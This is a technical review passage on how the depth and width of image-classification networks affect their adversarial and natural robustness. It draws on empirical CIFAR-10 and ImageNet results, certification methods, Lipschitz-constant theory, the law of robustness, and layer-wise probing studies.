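Gowal and colleagues trained wide residual networks at four depths and three widths. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attack. The second number in each cell is for networks also trained on 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier.

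| Layers | 10 times standard width | 15 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.8%, 58.4% | 51.8%, 59.8% | 51.8%, 59.9% |
| 34 | 51.2%, 58.5% | 51.1%, 59.6% | 52.9%, 60.9% |
| 40 | 51.9%, 59.5% | 52.2%, 60.4% | 53.2%, 61.0% |
| 46 | 52.0%, 59.4% | 52.7%, 60.6% | 53.2%, 61.1% |

The most informative pair is WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20. Both took about five hours to train, and by the usual calculation they have 147 and 146 million parameters. Their accuracy on unaltered images was also nearly the same (86.7% and 86.9%). Neither size nor accuracy on unaltered images therefore explains why the deeper network, WRN-46-15, was more accurate under attack, by 0.96 points without the extra images and 0.66 points with them.

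Ten repeated runs of WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, so the two leads are roughly three and two times the variation we'd expect between single runs. This is reasonable evidence that depth helps, though it comes from only one pair of network shapes.

Elsewhere in the grid, without extra images, going from 28 to 46 layers gained 1.0 to 1.5 points and doubling the width gained 1.0 to 1.7. Adding the layers multiplies the parameter count by about 1.8, while doubling the width multiplies it by about 4, so increasing depth took fewer additional parameters per point gained. Both gains were much smaller than the 7.6 points that WRN-28-10 gained from the extra images.

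### Wider networks and the strength of the penalty

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) split robust accuracy into accuracy on the original images and perturbation stability. A network is stable on an image if no allowed change to the image alters the network's answer. To count towards robust accuracy, the answer must also be correct. A network can be perfectly stable but inaccurate, for example if it gives every image the same label.

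Many training methods balance the two parts with a setting called *λ*:

loss on the original image + *λ* × (extra loss that the attack causes)

A larger *λ* favours stability over ordinary accuracy. The researchers trained 34-layer networks of three widths with several values of *λ*, using a popular variant of adversarial training called TRADES. They tested the networks with PGD-20:

| Width | *λ* | Correct on originals | Stable | Correct and stable |
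|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 18 | 70.1% | 74.6% | 47.0% |
| 5 | 18 | 80.0% | 73.8% | 55.4% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At each *λ*, wider networks were less stable. Earlier researchers had tuned *λ* to 6 on a small ResNet-18 and then reused that value. At this setting, the loss of stability between width 5 and width 10 cancelled the gain in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues chose the best *λ* for each width, the widest network scored highest, at 56.4%, compared with 55.6% for width 5 and 48.0% for width 1. On CIFAR-100, the ranking of widths 5 and 10 also reversed when *λ* rose from 6 to 18.

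Stability also counts images that a network gets wrong both before and after the attack, so its fall is less worrying than it seems. At *λ* = 6, such images (the second-to-last column minus the last) make up 21.5% of the total for the thinnest network and 13.1% for the widest. Among images they had labelled correctly, the widest network withstood the attack on 63.8% and the thinnest on 62.7%. The thinnest network's higher stability therefore comes entirely from its consistent mistakes.

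The link between width and instability may also depend on the training method and type of network. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) found that stability increased with width in small fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. In the eight-layer networks for handwritten digits, stability dipped at small widths when the narrow networks trained for up to seven passes through the data and the widest for only two. The dip disappeared when all of them trained for seven passes.

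### Shrinking only the last stage

The standard WRN-34-10 has five blocks in each of its three stages. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Hanxun Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the number in each stage among one, three, five, seven and nine, and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. Adding parameters did not reliably improve robustness. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and robustness varied by up to six points among networks with about 20 million.

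The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, and it used half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th. When the researchers changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

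Width followed a similar pattern. Narrowing only the last stage from ten to four times the standard width raised PGD-20 accuracy from about 52% to 55% and reduced the parameters from about 46 million to 17 million. But removing the last stage altogether left the network two points worse than the standard network.

These results help explain why parameter count predicts robustness poorly. When every stage has the same number of blocks, the last stage holds about three quarters of the weights but does only a third of the computation, because its layers are wider and its spatial grid is smaller. Making the whole network bigger therefore puts most of the new parameters in the stage where they seem to help least.

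The researchers then doubled the width of the reduced network to make WRN-34-R, which has about as many parameters as WRN-34-12. WRN-34-R scored 55.35% against PGD-20, while WRN-34-12 scored 53.09%. Under AutoAttack, its lead was only 0.85 points (50.03% to 49.18%). WRN-34-R needs twice as many operations because more of its weights are in the early stages, where the grid is larger. The smaller network with the reduced last stage is better evidence, since it gained robustness with fewer parameters and less computation.

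### Deep and narrow at equal compute

Shihua Huang and colleagues varied the number of blocks in each stage from 2 to 11 and, separately, the width from 4 to 20 times the standard. They found "no substantial correlations" between robustness and either total depth or total width. The best networks again had a smaller last stage, with blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 and widths in the ratio 2:2.5:1.

Next they fixed the number of operations and traded width for depth. They measured the balance as

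depth share = total blocks / (total blocks + total width multipliers)

where both totals cover all three stages. Robustness rose until the depth share reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. The standard WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and three width multipliers of 10, a share of 0.29. For the same computation, their rule gives 35 blocks with multipliers of 5, 7 and 3, a share of exactly 0.7. This network was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters and needs 8 times as many operations.

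This is compatible with the finding that depth and width have no clear overall effect. Adding blocks can help or hurt depending on the stage, so the effects partly cancel when all arrangements are plotted together. The second experiment used the favoured arrangement throughout and compared only networks that needed the same amount of computation.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a depth and width rule that would work for ImageNet networks, which usually have four stages. They sampled networks of about 26 million parameters and calculated each one's width-to-depth ratio by dividing the channels in each stage by its number of blocks and averaging over all stages except the last. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50's ratio is 32, so it is wider and shallower than networks in this range. Training became unstable when the ratio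 was close to zero, which fits Shihua Huang and colleagues' finding that too much depth also does harm.

To test the rule, Peng and colleagues changed ResNet-50's stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks to 5, 8, 13 and 1, and made the layers narrower. The parameter count stayed at about 26 million. ImageNet accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, rose from 30.6% to 33.9%. Repeated runs varied by about 0.15 points. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 56.1% to 57.9%, so part of the gain may reflect a better classifier. The smaller last stage could account for some of the rest.

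Robustness also depends on how a network distributes its channels between and within blocks. In *RobArch* (2023), an earlier study by much of the same team, ImageNet networks with 25 to 26 million parameters but different channel distributions ranged from 25.3% to 32.1% accuracy under a similar attack.

### What the comparisons held equal

Much of the conflict disappears once we convert the networks to Peng and colleagues' ratio of channels to blocks. By this measure, lower numbers mean deeper and narrower networks:

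| Network | Channels per block |
|---|---|
| WRN-28-20 | 120 |
| WRN-28-10 | 60 |
| WRN-46-15 | 51 |
| ResNet-50 | 32 |
| Shihua Huang and colleagues' 35-block network | 11 |
| Peng and colleagues' reshaped ResNet-50 | 9 |

The two recommended designs fall in the same narrow range, even though one group matched networks by operations on CIFAR-10 and the other matched them by parameters on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues' result supports this, since WRN-46-15 is much closer to that range than WRN-28-20. Most networks in this literature are probably too wide and shallow for their size, so adding depth helps up to a point.

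Wu and colleagues' results still raise a serious objection to the experiments that favoured deep networks, which generally used the same training settings for every shape. Shihua Huang and colleagues' default was TRADES with a penalty of 6, at which Wu and colleagues' widest network scored more than two points below its best. The wide networks may therefore have scored lower partly because the penalty was too weak for them. Wu and colleagues varied only width, so their results don't show whether deep, narrow networks would gain just as much from retuning. Finding out would require tuning the penalty separately for each shape, which takes a lot of computation when every network needs adversarial training.

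*NERO-Net* (2026) points out that both Huang studies tested only adversarially trained networks. A network shape might do well because it is robust in itself or because it responds well to adversarial training, and the studies don't distinguish between these explanations. The difference may not matter when choosing a network for adversarial training, but it matters a great deal for predicting how deep and wide networks behave when trained without it.

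Training also has a larger effect than shape. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared ResNet-50 with the much larger WRN-70-16, training each with and without adversarial images. Switching networks changed the boundaries between labels less than changing the settings of adversarial training did, and much less than switching between ordinary and adversarial training. In Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, increasing the number of computer-generated training images from 1 million to 50 million raised WRN-70-16's AutoAttack accuracy from 65.0% to 70.7%. With the larger training set, reshaping the network and changing its blocks added only 0.4 points.

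Larger networks could in principle fit adversarial training images while doing much worse on new ones. *Concave Certificates* (2026) varied depth and width separately in a small network and found that neither made the gap between training and test performance grow uncontrollably, though the networks had at most six layers.

### Depth when robustness comes with a guarantee

AutoAttack can fail to find a damaging change, so some researchers train networks whose robustness they can prove. A certificate for an image guarantees that no change below a given size will alter the network's label. The certified score is the share of test images that have a certificate and that the network labels correctly. It can understate robustness, since a network may be robust on an image even if no one can prove it.

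A common way to certify robustness is to calculate a limit on how much the network can magnify any change to its input. An image is certified if the correct label leads by more than the largest possible shift in the scores. The network's limit is usually calculated by multiplying the limits of its blocks, so it grows quickly with depth in residual networks. If the layers inside a block magnify a change by at most *K*, the block with its shortcut has a limit of 1 + *K*. With *K* = 1, each block doubles the limit, and 18 blocks give more than 260,000. The true magnification is usually far smaller, because the change that passes through the layers rarely lines up with the one that takes the shortcut.

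Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, replaced the usual block with *x* + Conv(*x*), a single convolution plus a shortcut, and moved the nonlinear step to after the addition. The block is then one linear operation, so its limit can be calculated much more accurately. They compared three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, all with 256 channels:

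| Blocks | No shortcuts | Ordinary residual blocks | Modified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Depth improved the certified score only with the modified blocks, and tripling the number of blocks added just 1.1 points. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. The ordinary residual networks may have become more robust with depth in ways that the loose limit didn't capture, or training against that limit may have kept them from becoming more robust. Hu and colleagues guaranteed robustness only to very small changes, measured by their combined size over the whole image, so these percentages aren't comparable with the PGD and AutoAttack scores above.

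### From attacked images to natural ones

Adversarial training seems to help with some natural changes but not others. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli (2025) tested 36 vision models on random noise, masks, altered objects, ImageNet-C corruptions and images in unusual styles such as drawings. ResNet-50s with additional adversarial training were more robust to changes in structure but not to changes in colour. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that effective robustness to adversarial images was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

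Zimmerli also found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the rate at which these changes caused errors by an average of 13.4%, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in training data. Zimmerli calls these tests attacks, but most of them measure natural robustness. The 36 models also differed in training method and data quality, and model size combines depth with width. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on much larger ones, so we can infer little about any particular dataset from the average effect of data.

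The clearest evidence about width comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, which found that widening kept helping adversarially trained ResNet-50s adapt to new datasets after it had stopped helping ordinary ones. When the researchers trained only a new final classifier and left the rest of the network unchanged, the best adversarially trained networks outscored the ordinary ones on all 12 datasets, which included aircraft, food and flowers. The gain was 14.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.1 on CIFAR-100, but only 0.2 on pets.

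The large CIFAR gains may be due more to image size than to unfamiliar objects. CIFAR thumbnails become blurry when enlarged for an ImageNet network, so a network that ignores tiny pixel differences loses little useful detail. When the researchers shrank the images in all 12 datasets to thumbnail size and enlarged them again, the effect of adversarial training became much more similar across datasets.

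Ordinary accuracy may also explain part of the benefit from width. Among networks with the same strength of adversarial training, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.97). A wider network might adapt better just because it is a better classifier. If so, width mainly restores some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, which would also explain why ordinary networks gain less from width.

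## What mathematical theory predicts

A theorem can cover every network of a given depth and width, not just those that someone has trained and tested, but it relies on simplifying assumptions. The main theorems on robustness rest on different assumptions and use different measures of robustness, so they can seem to contradict each other.

### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

The intuition that errors grow from layer to layer has an exact form. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can move per unit change of input. For a network *f*, it is the smallest number *K* for which

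‖*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)‖ ≤ *K* ‖*u* − *v*‖

holds for every pair of images *u* and *v*. The double bars stand for the length of a difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If *K* is 3, changing an image by a length of 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.3.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the rules for combining layers. If one layer stretches a difference by at most *K*₁ and the next by at most *K*₂, the two together stretch it by at most *K*₁ × *K*₂. For *D* layers this gives the product bound:

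*K* ≤ *K*₁ × *K*₂ × … × *K*_*D*

The limit for each layer is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen any input. Replacing negative numbers with zero does not raise this limit, because it never moves two numbers further apart. Multiplying the layers' limits together gives an upper bound on how much the network can enlarge a change to its input. If every layer has a limit of 1.1, the bound is about 6.7 for 20 layers and about 117 for 50.

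A network can stretch shifts far less than the bound allows. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal shifts and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer stretches a shift by at most a factor of 2, so the product bound is 4, but every shift leaves the second layer at its original size. A network reaches the bound only if the shift leaving each layer points in exactly the direction the next layer stretches most.

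In real networks, the product bound is far larger than the measured sensitivity. For one feed-forward network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product bound of 998, a tighter bound of 407 and a largest measured value of 28. For a ResNet-50, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports a product bound about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the greatest sensitivity measured at any of 200,000 ImageNet photographs.

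The true Lipschitz constant lies between the measured value and the product bound, and computing it exactly is impractical. Khromov and Singh think it is much closer to the measured value. To look for worse cases, they blended the 1,000 photographs at which a ResNet-18 was most sensitive, and sensitivity rose by less than a factor of two. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the product bound remains popular because it is easy to compute. But its growth with depth is almost no evidence about whether a trained 50-layer network is more sensitive than a 20-layer one.

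### Residual connections and normalisation

As with the certified networks, a residual block's limit is 1 plus the limit of its layers. The block's limit is therefore always at least 1, even when the block shrinks every difference. For example, a block whose layers output −*x*/2 halves its input, but its calculated limit is 1.5.

Batch normalisation also changes the calculation. After training, it divides each channel by a fixed number, the channel's typical spread during training, and multiplies the result by a learned factor. A channel with a spread of 0.5 and a factor of 1 therefore doubles every difference that passes through it. The size of the preceding weights has almost no effect, because halving them also halves the spread, and the division cancels the change.

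Transformers are even harder to bound. Their attention step multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its gain can grow with the size of the input. Khromov and Singh point out that ordinary ViTs have no finite product bound.

### Sensitivity to a random shift

The Lipschitz constant describes the worst possible change, but camera noise pushes an image in a more or less random direction. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, analysed this average case. Their measure is

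*P*(*f*, *ε*) = average of ‖∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ(*x* − *x̂*)‖

Here *x* is an image, *x̂* is a random point within distance *ε* of it, and ∇*f*(*x*) lists how quickly each score changes with each pixel value. The average is over images, random points *x̂* and random starting weights.

Zhu and colleagues call this quantity perturbation stability, which is confusing because a larger value means that the scores move more and the network is less robust. Wu and colleagues use the same name for a quantity that increases with robustness. "Average sensitivity" is a clearer name for Zhu and colleagues' quantity.

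The analysis depends on how far training moves the weights. In lazy training, the weights stay close to their random starting values. A very wide network can learn this way because thousands of tiny adjustments add up to a large change in its output. Researchers can then estimate its sensitivity after training from the untrained network, which is much easier to analyse. In non-lazy training, the weights move far from their starting values.

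For fully connected networks in lazy training, Zhu and colleagues derived the bound

*P*(*f*, *ε*) / *ε* ≲ [ √(*L*³*m*/*d*) · e^(−*m*/*L*³) + √(*o*/*d*) ] · *γ*^(*L*−2)

*L* is the number of layers, *m* the number of units in each hidden layer, *d* the number of input values and *o* the number of output scores. The symbol ≲ means "at most, apart from a constant factor". *γ* is the typical gain of a hidden layer, which depends on the initialisation (the rule for choosing the random starting weights).

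### Where the initialisation enters

Consider a small shift that reaches a hidden layer whose starting weights have standard deviation *β*. Each of the layer's *m* units adds up the entries of the shift with random weights, and on average this multiplies the squared length of the shift by *mβ*². The nonlinear step then sets about half of the units to zero, which halves the squared length. The result is

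*γ*² = *mβ*² / 2

LeCun initialisation uses *β*² = 1/*m*, so *γ*² is ½ and a typical shift shrinks to 71% of its length in each hidden layer. A 20-layer network has 18 such layers, which together shrink the shift by a factor of 512. He initialisation uses *β*² = 2/*m* to make up for the units set to zero, so *γ* is 1 and a typical shift keeps its length through any number of layers. The same is true of neural tangent kernel (NTK) initialisation.

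A wide, He-initialised layer can stretch a shift by a factor of at most about 2.8, so the worst-case product bound for those 18 layers is about 134 million, far above the typical factor of 1.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth helps under LeCun initialisation. But their network has no normalisation and no constant terms, so the image passes through the same multiplications as the shift. Both the scores and the shift therefore shrink by a factor of 512, which leaves their relative size unchanged. Training has to make the scores large again to fit the labels, which would probably bring the sensitivity back. Zhu and colleagues also warn that deep networks are hard to train from this initialisation.

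### Width and depth under He initialisation

When *γ* is 1, depth matters only through the first term in the brackets, which allows for how much training might have changed the network's sensitivity. The table gives the value of the bracketed expression for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values and ten labels. Because the constant factor is unknown, these values are useful only for comparison with each other.

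| Layers | Width 100 | Width 1,000 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 45.1 | 46.3 |

As width grows, the bound rises and then falls to a constant. Zhu and colleagues describe this as width hurting robustness in the underparameterised regime and helping it in the overparameterised regime. According to the formula, the bound peaks at a width of *L*³/2, where *L* is the number of layers. This is 500 units for ten layers and 4,000 for twenty. The formula does not include the number of training images, although the usual meaning of "overparameterised" depends on it.

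Depth raises the bound, except in networks wide enough for the first term to vanish. A higher bound is only a weaker guarantee, so it doesn't prove that deeper networks are more sensitive. The proof also relies on results for networks whose width is large compared with their depth times the number of input values, so it only weakly supports the rising part of the curve, at small widths.

The bound still improves on earlier ones by Wu and colleagues and by Hanxun Huang and colleagues, in which sensitivity could keep growing with the square root of the width.

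For non-lazy training, Zhu and colleagues could analyse only two-layer networks early in training, with very small starting weights. In this setting, the bound falls steadily as width increases.

### Zhu and colleagues' experiments

Experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, matched the theory. They used fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer. At every depth, average sensitivity first rose with width and then fell. It increased with depth under He initialisation and decreased under LeCun initialisation. In two-layer networks with non-lazy training, average sensitivity was much lower and fell with width across the whole range.

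The pattern was less clear in networks closer to those used in practice. Sensitivity was higher in a ResNet-34 than in a ResNet-18, as the theory suggests for He initialisation, but it rose and fell only slightly with width.

A network with more sensitive scores doesn't necessarily mislabel more images. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, ResNet-34 kept more of its accuracy on altered images than ResNet-18. If a network has larger gaps between its scores, the scores can move further before the label changes, and Zhu and colleagues' measure doesn't account for those gaps.

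Starting weights also probably don't determine how sensitive a fully trained network is. Khromov and Singh followed two fully connected networks through training on a small synthetic dataset. The greatest sensitivity they measured at any training example grew 63-fold in a network of width 256, and 40-fold even in one of width 65,536, where lazy training should be a good approximation. Non-lazy training is also a realistic alternative. Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-110 reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from their non-lazy starting weights and 92.9% from the usual ones.

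### Why a smooth fit needs more parameters

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) studied what properties any network must have if it fits noisy data, however it was trained. Labels are noisy when the image doesn't fully determine them, as when one person labels a bottle "lotion" and another labels it "soap dispenser". A network that fits such labels more closely than the noise should allow must have memorised some of them.

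Memorising *n* labels takes about *n* parameters, just as solving *n* equations takes *n* unknowns. Doing so smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant, takes about *n* × *d*, where *d* is the number of values in each image. Bubeck and Sellke's law is that a network with *p* parameters that fits the data below the noise level has, apart from constants and logarithms,

*K* ≥ √(*nd*/*p*)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so *nd*, the product of the two, is about 154 million. If we ignore the constants, a network with 1.54 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, and a network would need at least 154 million parameters to have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

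The proof starts with a single function, chosen before the data are drawn, and random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property of the data called isoperimetry. The function therefore can't be near +1 on a large share of images and near −1 on another large share. For at least one of the two labels, the chance that the function comes close to that label on a random image is at most about e^(−*d*/*K*²). Since both labels occur often, the chance of fitting all *n* images is at most about e^(−*nd*/*K*²).

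A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* functions that differ noticeably from one another. The chance that any of them fits is at most the number of functions times the chance for each, or

e^*p* × e^(−*nd*/*K*²)

This is tiny unless *p* is at least about *nd*/*K*², which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that *nd* parameters can be enough, by placing a smooth bump of the right height at every training image. Storing the location of each bump takes *d* numbers.

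### A law about size rather than shape

The arrangement of the parameters makes little difference because the proof depends only on the number of distinguishable functions. The law's minimum is nearly the same for four layers of 64 channels as for one layer of 128. The law therefore doesn't explain, for example, why Gowal and colleagues' WRN-46-15 withstood attacks better than the equally large WRN-28-20.

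Depth appears in one version of the law. For a network with *D* layers, Bubeck and Sellke first obtain √(*nd*/(*Dp*)). A larger *D* lowers this minimum, which seems to favour depth, but the factor of *D* comes from allowing the product bound to grow exponentially with depth. If the product bound stays moderate, *D* almost disappears from the formula. Bubeck and Sellke leave the true role of depth open.

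The law also needs a limit on the size of the weights, since a single very large weight could in principle encode many different functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with the usual nonlinear step need no such limit. With *m* hidden units, their Lipschitz constant is at least about √(*n*/*m*), up to a logarithmic factor. This is the same law stated in terms of width, because the number of parameters *p* in a two-layer network is about *m* × *d*.

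The assumption about the data matters more. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data in which extreme values are more common, provided there are enough training examples for the size of the network. For arbitrary data within a bounded region, however, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only a bound of √(*n*/*p*), according to Peter. This bound lacks the factor *d*, so it does not imply that smooth fitting takes thousands of times more parameters.

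Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which a model that trains only its last layer, leaving the others random, was not robust at any size. The law is also compatible with Hanxun Huang and colleagues' finding that some small networks withstood attacks better than much larger ones.

### Comparing the law with real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compared their theory with published results for adversarially trained networks on MNIST, a comparison they call highly speculative. MNIST's 60,000 digit images have 784 pixels each, but most combinations of pixels don't look like digits, so the effective dimension is lower. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they predicted that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the published results, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000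 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Their prediction matches these results better than the 60,000 parameters suggested by counting images alone.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" predicted that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than robustly trained networks had at the time. This estimate used the full collection of 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. A study cited in the paper puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With that value and the usual 1.28 million training images, *nd* (the number of images times the effective dimension) is only 51 million, less than the number of parameters in a ResNet-152. Until someone can measure the relevant dimension, we can't use the law to tell whether current networks are too small.

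It also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels. As Bubeck and Sellke note, stopping training early can avoid the problem.

### Stable classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying every score by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any labels. *The Price of Robustness* replaces it with class stability, the average distance from an image to the nearest input that receives a different label. A larger class stability means a more robust network.

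The new law sets a ceiling on class stability. If a classifier fits its training labels better than any classifier in its family could do on new data, its class stability is at most about

√(*p*/(*nd*))

again leaving out constants. There is also a small minimum ceiling that doesn't depend on *p*. With about as many parameters as training images, the ceiling is roughly 1/√*d*, so typical images lie very close to a change of label. Keeping them at a fixed distance while fitting the labels takes about *nd* parameters, as in the original law.

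This basic version covers a finite family of classifiers. For networks with continuously adjustable weights, the paper instead uses the top score's average lead divided by the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change this ratio.

The accompanying experiments varied width in networks trained to at least 99% accuracy on their training images. Class stability rose with width in both fully connected and convolutional networks. It also rose in networks whose units could only be on or off, so smoothly varying scores don't seem to be essential. These results support the link between size and stability, since the wider networks had more parameters. But the experiments did not compare deep and wide networks of equal size, so they can't show whether adding the same number of parameters through depth would have worked as well.

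### Why a new pose is out of reach

These results concern distances between pixel values, and most natural changes are large by that measure. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting each value by 8/255, as an attacker might, moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 12. Two photographs that differ by 0.25 at every value are about 97 apart. A Lipschitz limit that allows the scores to change by 1 under the attack would allow them to change by 8 between the two photographs, which could easily change the label.

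A photograph of a chair lying on a bed can differ from one of an upright chair by as many pixels' worth of change as it differs from one of a dog. A perfectly smooth network may still call the chair a dog, because smoothness limits how fast the scores change but doesn't ensure that distant images of the same object get the same label. The theory is more relevant to faint camera noise, where the pixel change is small and nearly random.

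*The Price of Robustness* treats resistance to small attacks as a special case of OOD robustness, but gives no bound on errors under other changes. The theoretical studies it cites on overparameterisation and OOD data reach different conclusions about whether extra parameters help. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, found harm in their analysis of memorised exceptions, such as waterbirds on land.

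## What successive layers gain and lose

Many researchers expect depth to help a network extract features but to make it less reliable on unfamiliar images. Both effects could occur in different layers of the same trained network. To test this, researchers attach a simple classifier to each layer and compare the classifiers' accuracy from the first layer to the last. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy rises through almost all the layers, as Alain and Bengio's linear probes showed for ResNet-50. On hard images and other datasets, the later layers raise accuracy less consistently.

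### The layer at which a prediction settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers of a network an image passes through before its predicted label stops changing. At each layer, they found the training images whose internal responses were closest to those of the test image, and took the most common label among them. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. For example, if the final answer is "cat" and the layer-by-layer labels are "dog" up to layer 4, "cat" at layer 5, "dog" at layer 6, and "cat" from layer 7 onwards, the prediction depth is 7.

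Networks classified images with a small prediction depth more accurately. They also learned those images earlier in training, and an attacker had to change the pixels more to alter the answer. Images with a large prediction depth tended to look harder to people too. Mayo and colleagues confirmed this link with their viewing-time measurements, which showed that a ResNet-50 settled on its answer in a later layer for images that people needed longer to recognise.

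This fits the idea that later layers help mainly with hard images. But an image close to the boundary between two labels might keep switching between them until the last few layers, whether or not those layers extract anything new. Prediction depth also doesn't depend on whether the final prediction is correct. If hard images needed more layers, extra depth should help mainly with them, but in Mayo and colleagues' results, the deeper ResNets improved about as much on easy ObjectNet images as on hard ones.

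### Right in an early layer, wrong at the end

Later layers also undo some correct answers. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) added classifiers at several depths to four kinds of convolutional network trained on three sets of small images. For about half of the images that a network finally got wrong, at least one earlier classifier had given the right label, an effect the paper calls destructive overthinking.

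An early classifier can correct some of the final one's mistakes and still be less accurate overall. Suppose the final classifier is right on 93 of 100 images and an early one on 80. If the early one is right on three of the final one's seven mistakes, it must be wrong on 16 images that the final one gets right. Using the early classifier for every image would fix three errors and add 16. The figure of one half also counts an image if any of several classifiers was right, so some of these early successes are probably luck.

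To benefit from the early answers, a network has to stop at different layers for different images. Kaya and colleagues stopped the network as soon as an internal classifier was confident enough. This mainly made the network faster, cutting average computation by more than half while preserving accuracy.

### The tunnel effect

The case against late layers is stronger when the images come from another dataset. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They then trained a linear probe on every layer. In each network, probe accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and then nearly levelled off. The researchers call the early layers the extractor and the rest the tunnel, which starts where the probe reaches 95% of the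 network's final accuracy:

| Network | Training set | Layer where the tunnel starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 |

The OOD test used the unchanged CIFAR-10 networks with new probes trained to distinguish ten CIFAR-100 classes. In most experiments, the probe on the last layer before the tunnel was the most accurate, and accuracy fell in later layers. ResNet-34's accuracy briefly recovered at layer 29, the end of its second-to-last stage. Without residual connections, the recovery disappeared and the overall decline was steeper.

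The probes in this test learn new classes from labelled examples, whereas ObjectNet and ImageNet-C keep the same classes and the classifier gets no further training. When the researchers tried several other datasets, accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its photographs from ImageNet. The tunnel may therefore reduce accuracy much less when only the photographs are new.

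In the fully connected networks, the tunnel started at layer 4 regardless of depth, so all the added layers became part of the tunnel. The same was true of the VGGs, where the tunnel started at layer 7 in both VGG-16 and VGG-19. In the ResNets, some of the added layers became part of the extractor, since the tunnel started at layer 13 in ResNet-18 and at layer 20 in ResNet-34. Width had a smaller and less regular effect. Increasing the width from a quarter of the standard to double made the tunnel start one layer earlier in the VGGs and two layers earlier in ResNet-18, but in ResNet-34 the tunnel started at layer 24 at both widths.

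The tunnel resembles the block structure that Nguyen and colleagues found, in which many consecutive layers have almost the same representation. But the tunnel's layers still contribute to the network's performance, which dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel weights of a VGG-19 to their values before training.

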